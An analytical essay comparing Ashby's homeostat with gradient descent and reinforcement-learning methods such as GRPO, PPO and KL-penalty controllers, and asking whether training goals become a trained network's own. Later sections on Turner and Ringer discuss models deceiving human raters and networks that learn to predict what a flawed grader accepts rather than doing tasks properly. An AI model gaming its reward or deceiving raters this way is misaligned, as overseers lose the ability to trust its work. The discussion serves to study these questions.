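Ashby set the homeostat's limits himself, and he attributes an animal's limits to its genes. Higher animals have too few genes to specify every connection in the nervous system, so he suggests that the genes specify general rules. They have to provide the step-mechanisms and the species' essential variables, and place the triggering limits in the right relation to the limits of survival. A growing animal can then repeat the same kinds of parts without separate instructions for each. Ashby doesn't estimate how many genes this would take, but he thinks it may be fewer than the number available.

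He then asks whether natural selection could have produced such genes. He imagines an organism whose reactions never change. A mutation gives it one step-mechanism, which changes value when the organism is in distress but before any essential variable has passed its limit. If this improves the organism's chance of survival even slightly, the mutation may spread, and later mutations may add further step-mechanisms. The argument shows only that ultrastability could evolve by small steps, and in the next chapter Ashby admits that direct evidence of step-mechanisms in living organisms is "almost entirely lacking".

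If Ashby is right, selection shapes an animal's limits, the limits guide learning, and learning shapes behaviour. One might conclude that the goal really belongs to selection. Ashby's remark that whatever controls R controls the system's goal seems to support this, because selection shaped the animal's sense organs as well as its limits.

But a process can determine a goal without having that goal. Someone who puts a green filter on Ashby's light-seeking machine makes it seek green places, but need not care about green places themselves. When a cat moves away from a fire, its own skin, nerves and muscles correct its temperature, while selection can only change how common particular temperature limits are among later cats. If the inherited limits became harmful in a new environment, each cat would still regulate itself by them.

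Selection therefore explains the origin of an individual animal's goal. Over many generations, it can also revise a population's limits when they no longer favour reproduction. Even then, selection resembles a training reward more than a thermostat, because it does not return the population to a fixed level of reproduction.

Selection can also give an animal a stopping rule that differs from the condition it serves. Ashby mentions dogs with an opening in the oesophagus, so that water they swallowed never reached the stomach. After some hours without water, they drank roughly enough to have made up the deficit, then stopped. Some mechanism must have measured the drinking itself. An intact dog's body normally gains as much water as the dog swallows, so ordinary drinking would not show which amount made it stop.

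In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look for the norms of behaviour in an agent's present organisation rather than in evolutionary selection. They base these norms on how the agent's goals and its patterns of perception and movement depend on one another, and they define failure as a breakdown of coordination among these. They apply this account to the A-not-B error, in which an infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place keeps reaching there after seeing someone hide it in another. If they are right, an observer could identify the infant's goal and its mistake without knowing the history of the species. Their proposal supports treating selection as the origin of a goal, but it gives learned patterns of action a larger role in setting norms than Ashby's limits do.

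### The designer's norm

An organism's limits come from its evolutionary history, but Ashby chose the homeostat's. He could have made its relays close at 30 degrees rather than 45. One objection is that the norm was therefore his and not the machine's, so the homeostat cannot explain how an organism comes to have a goal.

In *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, Šekrst (2026) discusses a related criticism by Barandiaran and Moreno, who argue that early cybernetics reduced purpose to outward behaviour and feedback, whereas genuine purpose depends on norms internal to the system. Šekrst replies that Ashby's essential variables already meet this requirement. She considers them intrinsic because reorganisation begins inside the system when they pass certain thresholds, regardless of external conditions.

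The reply succeeds if an intrinsic norm is one that operates inside the system. The homeostat's relays are part of the machine, and they respond to a magnet at 45 degrees whatever pushed it there. But the objection concerns where the norm comes from and why it matters. An animal will die if its blood glucose goes too far outside its limits, whereas a homeostat with a magnet beyond 45 degrees just keeps changing its connections.

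Šekrst's argument is about organisms, whose viability constraints she attributes to autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continually produces and maintains itself. This further answer to the objection does not extend to the homeostat, which does not produce its own parts. She also defines norms by their function, as constraints that trigger reorganisation when the system violates them. The homeostat fits this definition, but only because the definition leaves open the origin of norms, which is what the objection is about.

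The fungal experiments she describes tell us more about memory than about the source of norms. Fukasawa and colleagues let a fungus grow from one block of wood to another, then moved the original block to fresh soil. More new threads grew from the side that had faced the second block. Šekrst notes that this side might simply have carried more fragments capable of growth. Even if it did not, the result would show only that earlier surroundings affected later growth, not that an internal threshold had triggered a reorganisation.

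Scholars also disagree about whether Ashby's theory and autopoiesis are compatible. *Life After Ashby* (Froese and Stewart, 2010) reports a growing consensus that autopoiesis, as the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela first conceived it, is not enough to distinguish the living from the non-living, in part because it does not meet normative requirements. *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology* (Bich and Arnellos, 2012) replies that Froese and Stewart wrongly read Ashby's assumptions into autopoiesis.

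According to Bich and Arnellos, Ashby describes fixed components that move between given states, and he treats life as keeping certain variables, such as temperature, constant. In Maturana and Varela's theory, a living system makes, transforms and breaks down its own components. Its structure changes continually while the network of production persists, and this process creates the conditions the system needs to survive. The homeostat can switch among the settings Ashby gave it but cannot make new parts or new settings. This gives a more specific basis to the objection that the homeostat's norm comes from its designer, because the homeostat's continued existence does not depend on whether it regulates successfully.

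*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) tries to identify essential variables from a system's own dynamics, without an observer having to stipulate them. A variable qualifies if the system's actions affect it, if it affects a measure the paper calculates from those dynamics, and if it can carry the system towards a region the system would drift into if it made no effort. An animal's energy reserves qualify, but a language model's weights do not, because the model neither avoids nor repairs damage to them. The position of a homeostat's magnet probably would not qualify either, since passing 45 degrees brings the machine no closer to breaking down.

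A system can fail this test and still correct a variable towards a setpoint. An ordinary thermostat does nothing to preserve itself, but it heats the room to the temperature its owner chose. The designer's-norm objection gives a reason to doubt that such a goal matters to the machine, but it does not show that the correction takes place in the designer. Once Ashby had set the relays, they would have operated as he had set them even if he had left the room.

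### Powers's reference values

The homeostat learned to give the trainer's response without acquiring the trainer's rule as a goal. The control theorist William Powers proposed a system that can acquire new goals as it learns. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), he argued that organisms control what they perceive. Each control system acts to reduce the difference between a perceptual signal and a reference signal, its setpoint.

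Powers arranged these systems in a hierarchy, in which the output of a higher system sets the references of lower ones. A driver, for example, has a reference for the car's position in its lane. The system that controls this position adjusts the reference for the angle of the steering wheel, and the system that controls the wheel adjusts the references for the arm muscles. In a crosswind, the driver may have to hold the wheel at a new angle to keep the car in the same part of the lane, so the lower reference changes while the higher one stays the same.

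The hierarchy changes by a process that Powers called reorganization. An organism is born with reference values for certain internal quantities that its survival depends on. When these quantities depart from their reference values, the error drives random changes in the organism's control systems until the error disappears. Reorganization needs no information about the outside world or about which action removed the error.

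So far this resembles Ashby's theory, with inborn references in place of limits and reorganization in place of step-mechanisms. But in Powers's theory, reorganization can produce control systems with references of their own. Suppose a hungry child learns to get food from a cupboard. A system of Ashby's kind needs only connections that lead from hunger to eating. Reorganization might instead produce a control system whose reference is the sight of the open cupboard. If the door sticks, this system will make the child pull harder, even though the stuck door has not yet affected the child's blood glucose.

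If someone moves the food to another room, opening the cupboard will no longer relieve hunger. Persistent hunger will drive further reorganization, which may change how the child uses the cupboard or remove the habit. If reorganization had stopped, the child could keep opening the cupboard skilfully, and get around new obstacles to opening it, even though it no longer led to food.

The same difference would appear in the trainer experiment. The homeostat acquired only a connection that produced the right movement. A machine of Powers's kind might instead acquire a control system that detected how magnet 2 moved relative to magnet 1, with opposite movement as its reference. If someone then weakened the connection between the magnets, the machine would detect the error and push magnet 2 harder. However, the fact that a design allows learned references is not evidence that a particular animal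 or network has acquired one.

A small addition to Ashby's example would give it a learned goal, like the setting of the learning thermostat. Suppose another part of the system sets b, the number added to the sensor's signal, and its step-mechanisms keep changing b until some essential variable returns to its limits. If the search ends with b at −20 and the step-mechanisms then stop working, U will keep a between 4 and 6, whether or not this still helps the essential variable.

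## Gradient descent compared with the homeostat's search

In both the homeostat and a network under training, a slow process changes the connections that determine how a fast process behaves. Let w stand for the connections (uniselector settings in the homeostat, weights in the network) and s for the state of whatever they act on, such as the positions of four magnets or a robot and its surroundings. The fast process follows s(next) = F(s, w), where w stays constant during a trial. The two systems differ in how w changes between trials.

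The homeostat's slow rule is:

w(next) = w, if every essential variable is within its limits
w(next) = a new random setting, if any of them is outside

This simplifies the machine a little, since the uniselectors step through fixed lists, and only in the units whose magnets have reached a limit. The rule for gradient descent is:

w(next) = w − η∇L(w)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the slope of the loss for each weight), and η (eta) is the step size.

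The homeostat's rule depends only on whether each magnet has crossed a limit. Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and a program can calculate these slopes exactly only if it has a formula linking the weights to the loss. Reinforcement learning usually has to estimate the slopes from randomly sampled actions, which makes it more like the homeostat. Unlike the homeostat, though, it uses the results to choose the direction of the next change.

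### One regulator and two searches

A regulator with one adjustable number illustrates these differences. At each step, it changes x, the deviation from some desired value, according to x(next) = (1 − k)x. The adjustable number k is the gain, the fraction of the deviation that the regulator removes in one step. A gain of 1 removes all of it, a gain of 0.1 leaves nine-tenths, and a gain of 1.9 overshoots and leaves nine-tenths on the other side of the desired value. The deviation shrinks for any gain between 0 and 2, and with a gain of −1 it doubles at every step.

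Suppose k starts at −1, x starts at 1, and the limits on x are −10 and 10. The deviation grows to 2, 4 and 8 while k stays the same. At the next step it reaches 16, and a homeostat-like search redraws k at random between −2 and 2. Half of that range lies between 0 and 2, so the draw has an even chance of success. If each draw succeeds independently with probability p, the search takes 1/p draws on average, as Ashby shows in his appendix. Here that means two draws. The search keeps the first gain that works, and it is as likely to keep a gain near 0.1 as one near 1.

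For gradient descent, let the loss be (1 − k)², the square of the fraction of the deviation that remains after one step. Its slope is −2(1 − k), so the rule becomes k(next) = k + 2η(1 − k). With η at 0.25, each update moves k halfway towards 1. Starting from −1, the gain goes to 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the loss falls from 4 to 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and about 0.016. The regulator is stable after the second update, but the updates continue because the slope is still not zero. The calculation does not use the limits on x, and k would change in the same way if x were resting at 0.

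A redraw from −1 can move k further from 1, for example to −1.8. Gradient descent moves k closer to 1 every time, provided the step size is suitable. Each update multiplies the distance between k and 1 by 1 − 2η, which is the regulator's equation with 2η in place of k. The slow loop is therefore also a regulator, with the gain as its variable and 1 as its setpoint, and it is stable only if 2η is between 0 and 2. With η at 1, k would alternate between −1 and 3 indefinitely.

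In place of a step size, the homeostat's designer had to choose a comparable number, the time between trials. Ashby let the uniselectors move only about every two or three seconds. He explains that if the next trial comes too soon, a good setting is replaced before its success is apparent, and if it comes too late, a bad setting may do serious damage. In the gain example, a gain of 0.01 would need 47 steps to bring x from 16 back inside its limit. A machine that redrew k after 20 steps would discard this gain even though it is stable.

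Many repetitions of the random search would leave surviving gains scattered between 0 and 2. Gradient descent would finish close to 1 from any starting gain, because this loss has a single lowest point. A large network's loss does not have a single lowest point, and two training runs that start from different random weights usually end with different weights, even when the trained networks perform equally well.

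The homeostat also stops and restarts its search without help. In the example, gradient descent keeps approaching 1 without reaching it, so someone has to decide when to end the training. Programmers make this decision outside the update rule, commonly by fixing the number of updates in advance or by stopping when the network no longer improves on examples held back from training.

### More than one environment

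Both searches can lose what they found earlier. If the homeostat adapts to environment A, then to B, and then returns to A, it has to search again, and Ashby notes that the second search is no quicker than the first. Similarly, a neural network that learns one task and then trains only on another often loses much of its ability at the first, which is one reason developers mix different kinds of examples during training.

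Ashby tried something like mixing on the homeostat. The operator occasionally reversed one of the hand-controlled connections, so the machine alternated between two environments. An early reversal made a uniselector move. The new setting happened to be stable with the connection either way round, so later reversals caused no changes. A setting that is stable in only one environment is lost at the next reversal, so alternation selects for settings that are stable in both.

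Suppose the regulator in the gain example spends half its time in a second environment that triples the effect of its actions, so that x(next) = (1 − 3k)x there. The regulator is stable in this environment only if k is between 0 and 2/3. Random redrawing would keep a gain only if it fell in that range, which is a sixth of the possible values, so it would take six draws on average. Gradient descent on the average of the two losses approaches a gain of 0.4, a compromise between the ideal gains of 1 for the original environment and 1/3 for the second. With a gain of 0.4, the regulator leaves 60 per cent of a deviation in the original environment and overshoots by 20 per cent in the second.

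Now suppose the second environment reverses the regulator's actions instead, so that x(next) = (1 + k)x. No gain is stable in both environments, so the random search would continue for as long as they alternated. Gradient descent would stop at k = 0, where the average loss, 1 + k², is lowest and its slope is zero. With that gain the regulator does nothing, and x stays wherever the last disturbance left it. An observer could tell from the homeostat's moving uniselectors that it had failed, but would have to check the loss to tell that gradient descent had failed, because a gain that has stopped changing shows only that no slight adjustment would lower the average loss.

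### The cost of succeeding all at once

Ashby was frank about how long random search would take. He supposed that each setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, that these chances are independent, and that the search for a setting that suits one environment takes one second on average. For a setting that suits N environments, the average time in seconds is then:

t = (1/10) × 10^N

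Three environments take 100 seconds. Twenty take about 3,200,000,000 centuries. He concluded that brains evidently do not work this way.

Ashby expected the same difficulty if the homeostat had a hundred units rather than four. A system with one variable has an even chance of being stable, but with two variables the chance falls to about a quarter. To test larger systems, he filled square tables with random whole numbers between −9 and 9, treated each table as the connections of a linear system, and checked whether it was stable. He wrote that the results proved little, but they suggested that large systems assembled at random are seldom stable.

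Gradient descent avoids much of this search. Suppose there are twenty separate regulators like the one above, and a search redraws all twenty gains whenever any regulator is unstable. All twenty must then be stable in the same draw, which takes 2²⁰, or about a million, draws on average. Gradient descent on the sum of the twenty losses instead adjusts each gain using the slope of its own regulator's loss. If the gains start anywhere between −2 and 2 and η is 0.25, all the regulators will be stable after at most two updates, however many there are.

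This comparison overstates gradient descent's advantage, because the random search discards good gains along with bad ones. If each regulator redrew only its own gain, and only when it was unstable, a thousand regulators would all be stable after about eleven rounds on average. Ashby's solution was similar. He traced most of the difficulty to his assumption that every variable affects every other at once, and in later chapters he added variables that are constant for part of the time. While a variable is constant, it passes on no changes, so one part of the system can adapt without disturbing the rest.

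Gradient descent still has an advantage when the parts interact. The effect of one weight on a network's output usually depends on many others, so nobody can divide the network into regulators that each search alone. The gradient still gives a slope for every weight, calculated with the others at their present values. The slope is accurate only for small changes, which is why training takes many small steps and why the two-update result does not carry over to real networks. But programmers train networks with billions of weights this way, and redrawing that many weights at random until they all worked together would be hopeless.

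### Whether the changes must be jumps

The first edition of *Design for a Brain* defines an ultrastable system partly by its step-mechanisms, which stay constant and then jump. Gradient descent usually changes the weights by small amounts, so it would not qualify under that definition. But Ashby (1952) wrote "Ultrastability does not need step-functions!" in *Volume 16 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* the same year the book came out.

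In a later entry in the same volume, Ashby wrote that adaptation can use either step-functions or basins. A basin is a set of states from which a system moves to the same resting place. A ball in a landscape with several hollows can roll from one hollow into another, and so come to rest in a new place, without any sudden change in the landscape. Ashby also noted that a system might still benefit from step-functions. He kept returning to the subject, and the index page *Ultrastability* lists a 1955 entry on ultrastability without step-mechanisms. Di Paolo tells his students that step-functions were one possibility Ashby proposed for the second loop, and that the actual mechanism depends on the system.

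If ultrastability does not require jumps, gradient descent's small steps are no reason to exclude it. A better reason is that standard gradient descent changes the weights on every update, by an amount that depends on the slope, whether or not the network's performance is already acceptable. An ultrastable system leaves its connections alone while its essential variables are within their limits.

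Gradient descent, unlike the homeostat's search, also depends on smoothness. If a loss is flat everywhere except for a sudden drop, the slope on the flat part is zero and gives no indication of where the drop is. A random redraw might land beyond it. Neither method, however, can anticipate a sudden danger. Ashby imagined a homeostat connected to a powerful spring that, when the magnets pass through one particular state, is released and drags them away from the centre. The machine would not avoid that state, because nothing crosses a limit until the spring has been released. A network learning to drive has the same problem if its score stays constant until it crashes. Its developers can let it crash in a simulator and start again, whereas an animal may not get a second trial.

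### Zero gradient and low loss

The regulator with conflicting environments stopped at a useless gain because the update depends on the gradient, which was zero there. The gradient is zero at the lowest point of the loss, but also at the bottom of a shallower hollow, at the top of a hill, and at a saddle point, which is a low point in some directions and a high point in others.

According to one argument in the AI alignment literature, this shows that gradient descent has a true objective of its own, which is to bring the size of the gradient to zero, and that this objective can conflict with the loss the designers chose. Two training runs that differ only in their starting weights can end at different minima, one at the lowest point of the loss surface and the other at a higher local minimum. Both finish with a gradient of zero, so they do equally well by the supposed true objective, but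 the second has a higher loss. The argument also relies on the size of each change to the weights, which is proportional to the gradient, as one would expect if the gradient were the error that the process corrects.

The argument is right about where gradient descent can come to rest. But a resting condition need not be the quantity that a process reduces along the way, and a loss with one weight can separate the two:

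L(k) = k⁴/4 − k²/2

The slope of the loss is k³ − k, which is zero at a summit, where k is 0, and at the bottoms of two hollows, where k is 1 or −1. Suppose k starts at 0.1, where the slope is −0.099. A process that reduced the size of the slope would take k back to 0, the nearest place where the slope is zero. Gradient descent instead moves k toward 1, and the loss falls throughout. The size of the slope increases to about 0.38 when k is near 0.58, then shrinks to zero as k approaches 1.

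More generally, a small step changes the loss by about −η|∇L|², where |∇L| is the size of the gradient. This is never positive, so small steps do not raise the loss. The size of the gradient may grow or shrink, depending on how the loss curves. Gradient descent is therefore better described as a process that reduces the loss locally and stops when it can no longer do so. Both runs followed this same process, although they ended in different hollows.

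The summit corresponds to one of Ashby's "bizarre" terminal fields. If k starts at exactly 0, gradient descent leaves it there, although the slightest push would send it into one of the hollows. Training usually provides such a push, because programmers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and the estimate varies slightly from batch to batch. Ashby relied on random disturbances for the same purpose. Such disturbances easily dislodge a system from a summit, but they may be too weak to get it out of a deep hollow, even if a deeper one exists.

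The argument also applies the terms of inner alignment one level higher than usual, treating the human designer as the base optimizer and gradient descent as the mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues use "base optimizer" for gradient descent and "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. Training that settles at a high loss has produced a network that performs poorly, but this does not establish whether the network steers towards anything, or what it steers towards.

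### Training rules with limits

Some training rules do wait for a failure. The oldest well-known example is the perceptron, a classifier with a single unit that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and assigns the example to one class if the total is positive and to the other if it is negative. With the correct class y written as +1 or −1 and the inputs as x, the training rule is:

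w(next) = w + yx, if y(w·x) ≤ 0
w(next) = w, otherwise

The perceptron's total is w·x, where w is the weights and x is the inputs. Suppose the weights are (−1, 1), the inputs are (2, 1) and the correct class is +1. The total is −1, which has the wrong sign, so the learning rule adds the inputs to the weights and gives (1, 2). The total for the same example is now 4, so the example causes no further change. A total of 0.01 would also have left the weights unchanged. If some set of weights can classify every training example correctly, the perceptron will find one after a finite number of errors and keep it.

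The perceptron resembles the homeostat in what triggers a change and when the changes stop, but its changes are directed, since each one moves the total for the misclassified example towards the correct side. Classifiers today usually train on a smooth loss instead. One common choice is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is y(w·x). An example with a total of 4 on the correct side still has a slope of about −0.018 under this loss, so training keeps pushing the total further towards the correct side, but more gently.

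A different kind of limit occurs in group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the model produces a group of answers, and a program or another model gives each of them a reward. The method then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

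Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question, and each correct answer earns 1 and each incorrect one 0. If two are correct, those two each have an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six each have about −0.58. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes no reward gradient.

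This is like the homeostat, which leaves a successful setting alone. But the advantages are also zero if all eight answers are wrong. The homeostat changes its setting when it fails, whereas GRPO learns nothing from the rewards on a question that the model always fails, because it has to compare better and worse answers to work out how to change the weights. Developers can respond by choosing questions that the model sometimes gets right.

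Success also doesn't stop the updates permanently. If a model answers a question correctly 99 per cent of the time, about 8 per cent of its groups of eight answers will contain a mistake, and those groups will produce a gradient. Training on other questions changes the same weights, so the model's answers to a question can shift even when that question produces no gradient.

### Setpoints in the training code

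Developers of language models sometimes write an explicit setpoint into the training program. It usually concerns how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. Training that does nothing but maximize reward can push a model into strange text that happens to score well, so many methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the usual objective:

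J(θ) = E[r(x)] − β D_KL(π_θ, π₀)

E[r(x)] is the expected reward, θ stands for the weights, π_θ is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probability distributions over possible texts differ, and is zero if they are identical. The coefficient β sets how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from π₀.

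Suppose the original model gives two answers, A and B, with equal probability, and only A earns a reward, of 1. Without a penalty, training pushes the probability of A towards 100 per cent. With the penalty and β at 1, the objective is highest when the probability of A is about 73 per cent. If the model reached 90 per cent, training would bring it back down. The penalty thus gives training a resting point that it would not have with reward alone. The balance between the reward and the penalty determines that point, and nobody enters it as a target.

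Programmers can also specify the divergence itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of human feedback to language models, did this with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million weights. Training runs that used the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β. RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from an online textbook on such training, gives the two steps of the controller:

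e = (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2
β(next) = β(1 + 0.1e)

This controller regulates the divergence as a thermostat regulates temperature. β rises when the model has moved too far from the original, so that the stronger penalty pulls it back, and falls when the model has moved too little. Clipping limits each change in β to 2 per cent. In the example with two answers, a target of 0.37 corresponds to a probability of about 90 per cent for A. To reach it from a β of 1, the controller would need at least 39 updates to lower β to about 0.46.

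An adaptive version of proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, is closer to Ashby's limits. After each round of training, it measures the divergence d between the model before the round and the model after it, and compares this with a target:

β(next) = β/2, if d < d_target/1.5
β(next) = 2β, if d > 1.5 × d_target
β(next) = β, otherwise

With a target of 0.03, β stays the same as long as d is between 0.02 and 0.045. Outside that range it jumps, as a step-mechanism does, but in a direction that should correct the error. The model's weights keep changing whether or not d is in the range, so the limits control only the penalty. Unlike the target in the 2019 controller, this one restricts how far the model moves in each round, and many small moves could still take it a long way from where it began.

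The more widely used version of PPO limits the incentive to change in any one round, rather than setting a target divergence. With a typical setting, once an update has made a well-rewarded action more than 20 per cent more likely than it was before the round, that action stops contributing to the gradient. The homeostat's limits have the opposite effect, since crossing one starts a change.

These controllers are no longer always used. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used a fixed coefficient, and no part of the program corrected the divergence towards a target. The researchers closed the outermost feedback loop themselves, by training several models with different coefficients and comparing how people rated them. Human raters gave poor scores to models trained with a coefficient of 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

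More recent practice varies. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β again, in a method that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each pair, the method estimates what would happen under a slightly lower and a slightly higher β, and uses one of those values or the current one. The average of the values used becomes the starting β for the next batch. For example, if β starts at 0.100 and the method uses 0.099 for two pairs in a batch of four, 0.101 for one and 0.100 for the other, the next batch starts from 0.09975. This rule adjusts the penalty without a target for the divergence.

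Other developers drop the penalty. RLHF Book shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, with β set to 0. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence from the original model rose and then fluctuated. The program recorded the divergence, but with β at 0 this measurement did not affect the weights. The lecture describes these curves as healthy, so a run can evidently go well without a setpoint for divergence, at least when a program can check the answers. One run does not show how often this happens.

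When training uses a target divergence, both the target and the controller that compares it with the measured divergence are part of the training program. The model does not normally receive either number as an input. If a developer raised the target halfway through training, β would fall and the model would drift further from the original. Changing the target after the model was frozen would not affect the model. It would keep whatever habits the penalty had helped to produce, such as a preference for ordinary phrasing, but whether it also corrected departures from those habits would depend on what its trained weights compute.

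## Does the goal belong to the training process or to the trained network?

A network with two weights is small enough to check by hand whether a training target has become the network's own setpoint. At each step, the network reads a number x and changes it according to:

x(next) = x − kx + b

The weights are k and b. The training target is 3, and the loss is the square of the difference between x(next) and 3.

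Suppose the training examples start from many different values of x. Only k = 1 and b = 3 give a loss of zero on all of them, because −kx then cancels the old value and b supplies the new one. Gradient descent finds these weights, and the designers freeze the network. If someone pushes x to 8, the next value is 8 − 8 + 3, which is 3 again. If the designers later decide that they want 5 and change the loss to match, the network will still return x to 3, because the frozen network does not use the loss.

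As with the single weight in the earlier example, continued training would have repaired a fault in b. After the freeze, a fault that changed b to 4 would make the network hold x at 4 permanently.

If every training example starts at 3, the loss becomes (b − 3k)², which is zero whenever b = 3k. With k and b both at 0, the network leaves x where it is. With k at 0.5 and b at 1.5, it halves any deviation from 3 at each step. With k at 3 and b at 9, it holds x at 3 only until something disturbs it. A push to 3.1 sends x to 2.8, then 3.4, then 2.2, and the swings keep growing.

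The starting weights determine which of these solutions gradient descent finds. From k = 0 and b = 1, it approaches k = 0.3 and b = 0.9, and the network removes 30 per cent of a deviation at each step. From k = 0 and b = −1, it approaches k = −0.3 and b = −0.9, and deviations grow by 30 per cent at each step. Both runs have the same training target and end with a loss of practically zero, but only the first produces a network that steers towards 3. Every training example began at 3, so correcting deviations rather than amplifying them could not lower the loss.

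The designers could also make b an input that carries the current target, and vary it during training. Gradient descent then only has to find k = 1. The frozen network moves x to 3 when the input is 3 and to 5 when it is 5. Its designers can still change its goal, but so can anyone else who controls the input, as with the number Ashby added to his sensor's signal.

### Reward as a cause of goals

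Nobody can read the setpoint of a large network from its weights this easily, and researchers disagree about what kind of goal reward tends to produce. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a network without becoming what the network pursues. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward. An agent could fit this definition without representing reward explicitly.

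Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those that recognise trash and move the arm to grab it. Later the robot learns that the button changes its behaviour. Turner sees no reason why it would press the button itself. The computations that choose its actions are about trash, and pressing the button would only make it more likely to press buttons in future. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" implies that the recipient likes it.

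Turner's essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which make actions more likely when high reward followed them and do not plan with a model of the environment. One objection is that such training selects networks for high reward, so it should produce networks that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward, such as the colour of the doors in the red-door mazes. The two-weight network is a simple example. It achieves the lowest possible loss by holding x at 3, and it contains no representation of the loss.

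Another objection relies on theorems that guarantee that a learning algorithm will, under certain conditions, find the policy with the most reward. These theorems usually require the learner to try every action many times in every situation. Turner points out that real learners do not explore like this. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and a person's learning does not force them to travel across the world to try a drug, even if it might be extremely rewarding.

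Turner argued in part that a network early in training has no thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen. In a 2025 note, he concedes that he overlooked how language models learn. They are trained on ordinary text that discusses reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward that is already there. This weakens his case for language models more than for the trash robot, which starts with nothing learned about reward.

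*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) describes the same mechanism. In the usual reinforcement learning setup, the scores serve only to change the model's weights, and the model does not receive them. Instead of the common comparison to giving a dog a biscuit for sitting, Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. Eventually the dogs sit on command without any of them ever having had a biscuit.

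Ringer applies this to the common argument that a model deceives its human raters because it wants more reward. He separates two possibilities. Raters may approve of a misleading answer by mistake, and training will then make such answers more likely even if the model has no goal. Or training may produce a model with an internal goal closely correlated with the raters' approval, and the model may deceive them to achieve that goal.

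The breeding comparison fits random search better than gradient descent, which changes a single network in a calculated direction. A commenter on Ringer's post raises one consequence of this difference, questioning whether training must favour a model that pursues a goal correlated with reward. Such a model might score very well, but gradient descent has no path to it if the models with similar weights score badly.

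Ringer also concludes that a learned goal cannot be to get more reward, because the model does not see the reward. That holds for the setup he describes, but programmers can give the reward to the network as an input.

### A habit and a reward tracker

One reply to Turner uses a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers. At first the left lever always pays 1 and the right lever pays nothing. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left. If someone then freezes its weights and swaps the payoffs, it will keep choosing left indefinitely. Reward has selected a habit, as we would expect from Turner's argument.

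The same training algorithm can teach a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, to adapt without further changes to its weights. Suppose the network receives its previous choices and rewards as inputs, and the levers sometimes swap during training. The best policy is then to use recent rewards to work out which lever to choose. If the designers freeze the weights after training and swap the levers again, the network will choose the wrong lever a few times and then change to the other.

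The number of failures it should tolerate depends on how often swaps occur and how reliable the payoffs are. Suppose the better lever pays 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20 per cent, with a 1 per cent chance of a swap before each pull. If a long run of successes on the left lever ends in a failure, the probability that the right lever is now the better one rises to about 5 per cent. It rises to about 20 per cent after two failures in a row and about 51 per cent after three, so an ideal player would switch after the third. A network that approximates this calculation is learning from reward while its weights stay fixed.

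The comparison shows that an algorithm with no plans or model of the environment can produce a network that tracks reward. Evolution does not plan either, but it produced people who plan how to win board games. Turner's account of the update rule may be right, but it cannot by itself establish what the trained network pursues.

The recurrent network is still a weak example of a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. A short rule could behave much the same way by repeating the last choice while recent rewards are high and changing levers when they are low. Such a rule tracks reward as a thermostat tracks temperature. Earning reward is also the entire task, so the two never conflict. An experimenter could separate them by having the left lever dispense coins while the reward input registered 1 only for the right lever. A network that received no information about the coins would choose the right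 lever. A network that observed both the coins and the reward input might follow either one, depending on what its training had strengthened.

Another reply points to mistakes in the reward. Suppose a program grades a hundred tasks and gets five wrong, rewarding an incorrect answer and giving nothing for the correct one. A network that does every task properly earns 95, while one that predicts what the program will accept earns 100. Gradient descent may therefore favour the second network if it has learned enough about how the program grades. Defenders of Turner's view answer that the network may have acquired the goal of doing the tasks while the rewards were still reliable, and might then avoid exploring actions that would change that goal. The outcome depends on the order of training and on what the network has learned at each stage, which neither argument establishes.

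Some of the disagreement is about wording, because the "target of the RL agent" can mean the target of the training algorithm or the target of the policy it produces. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the weights to raise the expected reward, so reward is its target in a straightforward sense. The policy may steer towards reward, towards something that accompanied reward during training, or towards nothing.

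### The regress of learned goals

Philosophers who use reinforcement learning to model natural minds face a similar ambiguity. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a set of slides for a symposium talk, describes two demands on reward. Reward must be simple enough to work as an innate signal that updates the mind, and it must be what the agent ultimately tries to achieve.

He illustrates the updating role with temporal-difference learning, which compares what happens with what the learner expected:

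δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

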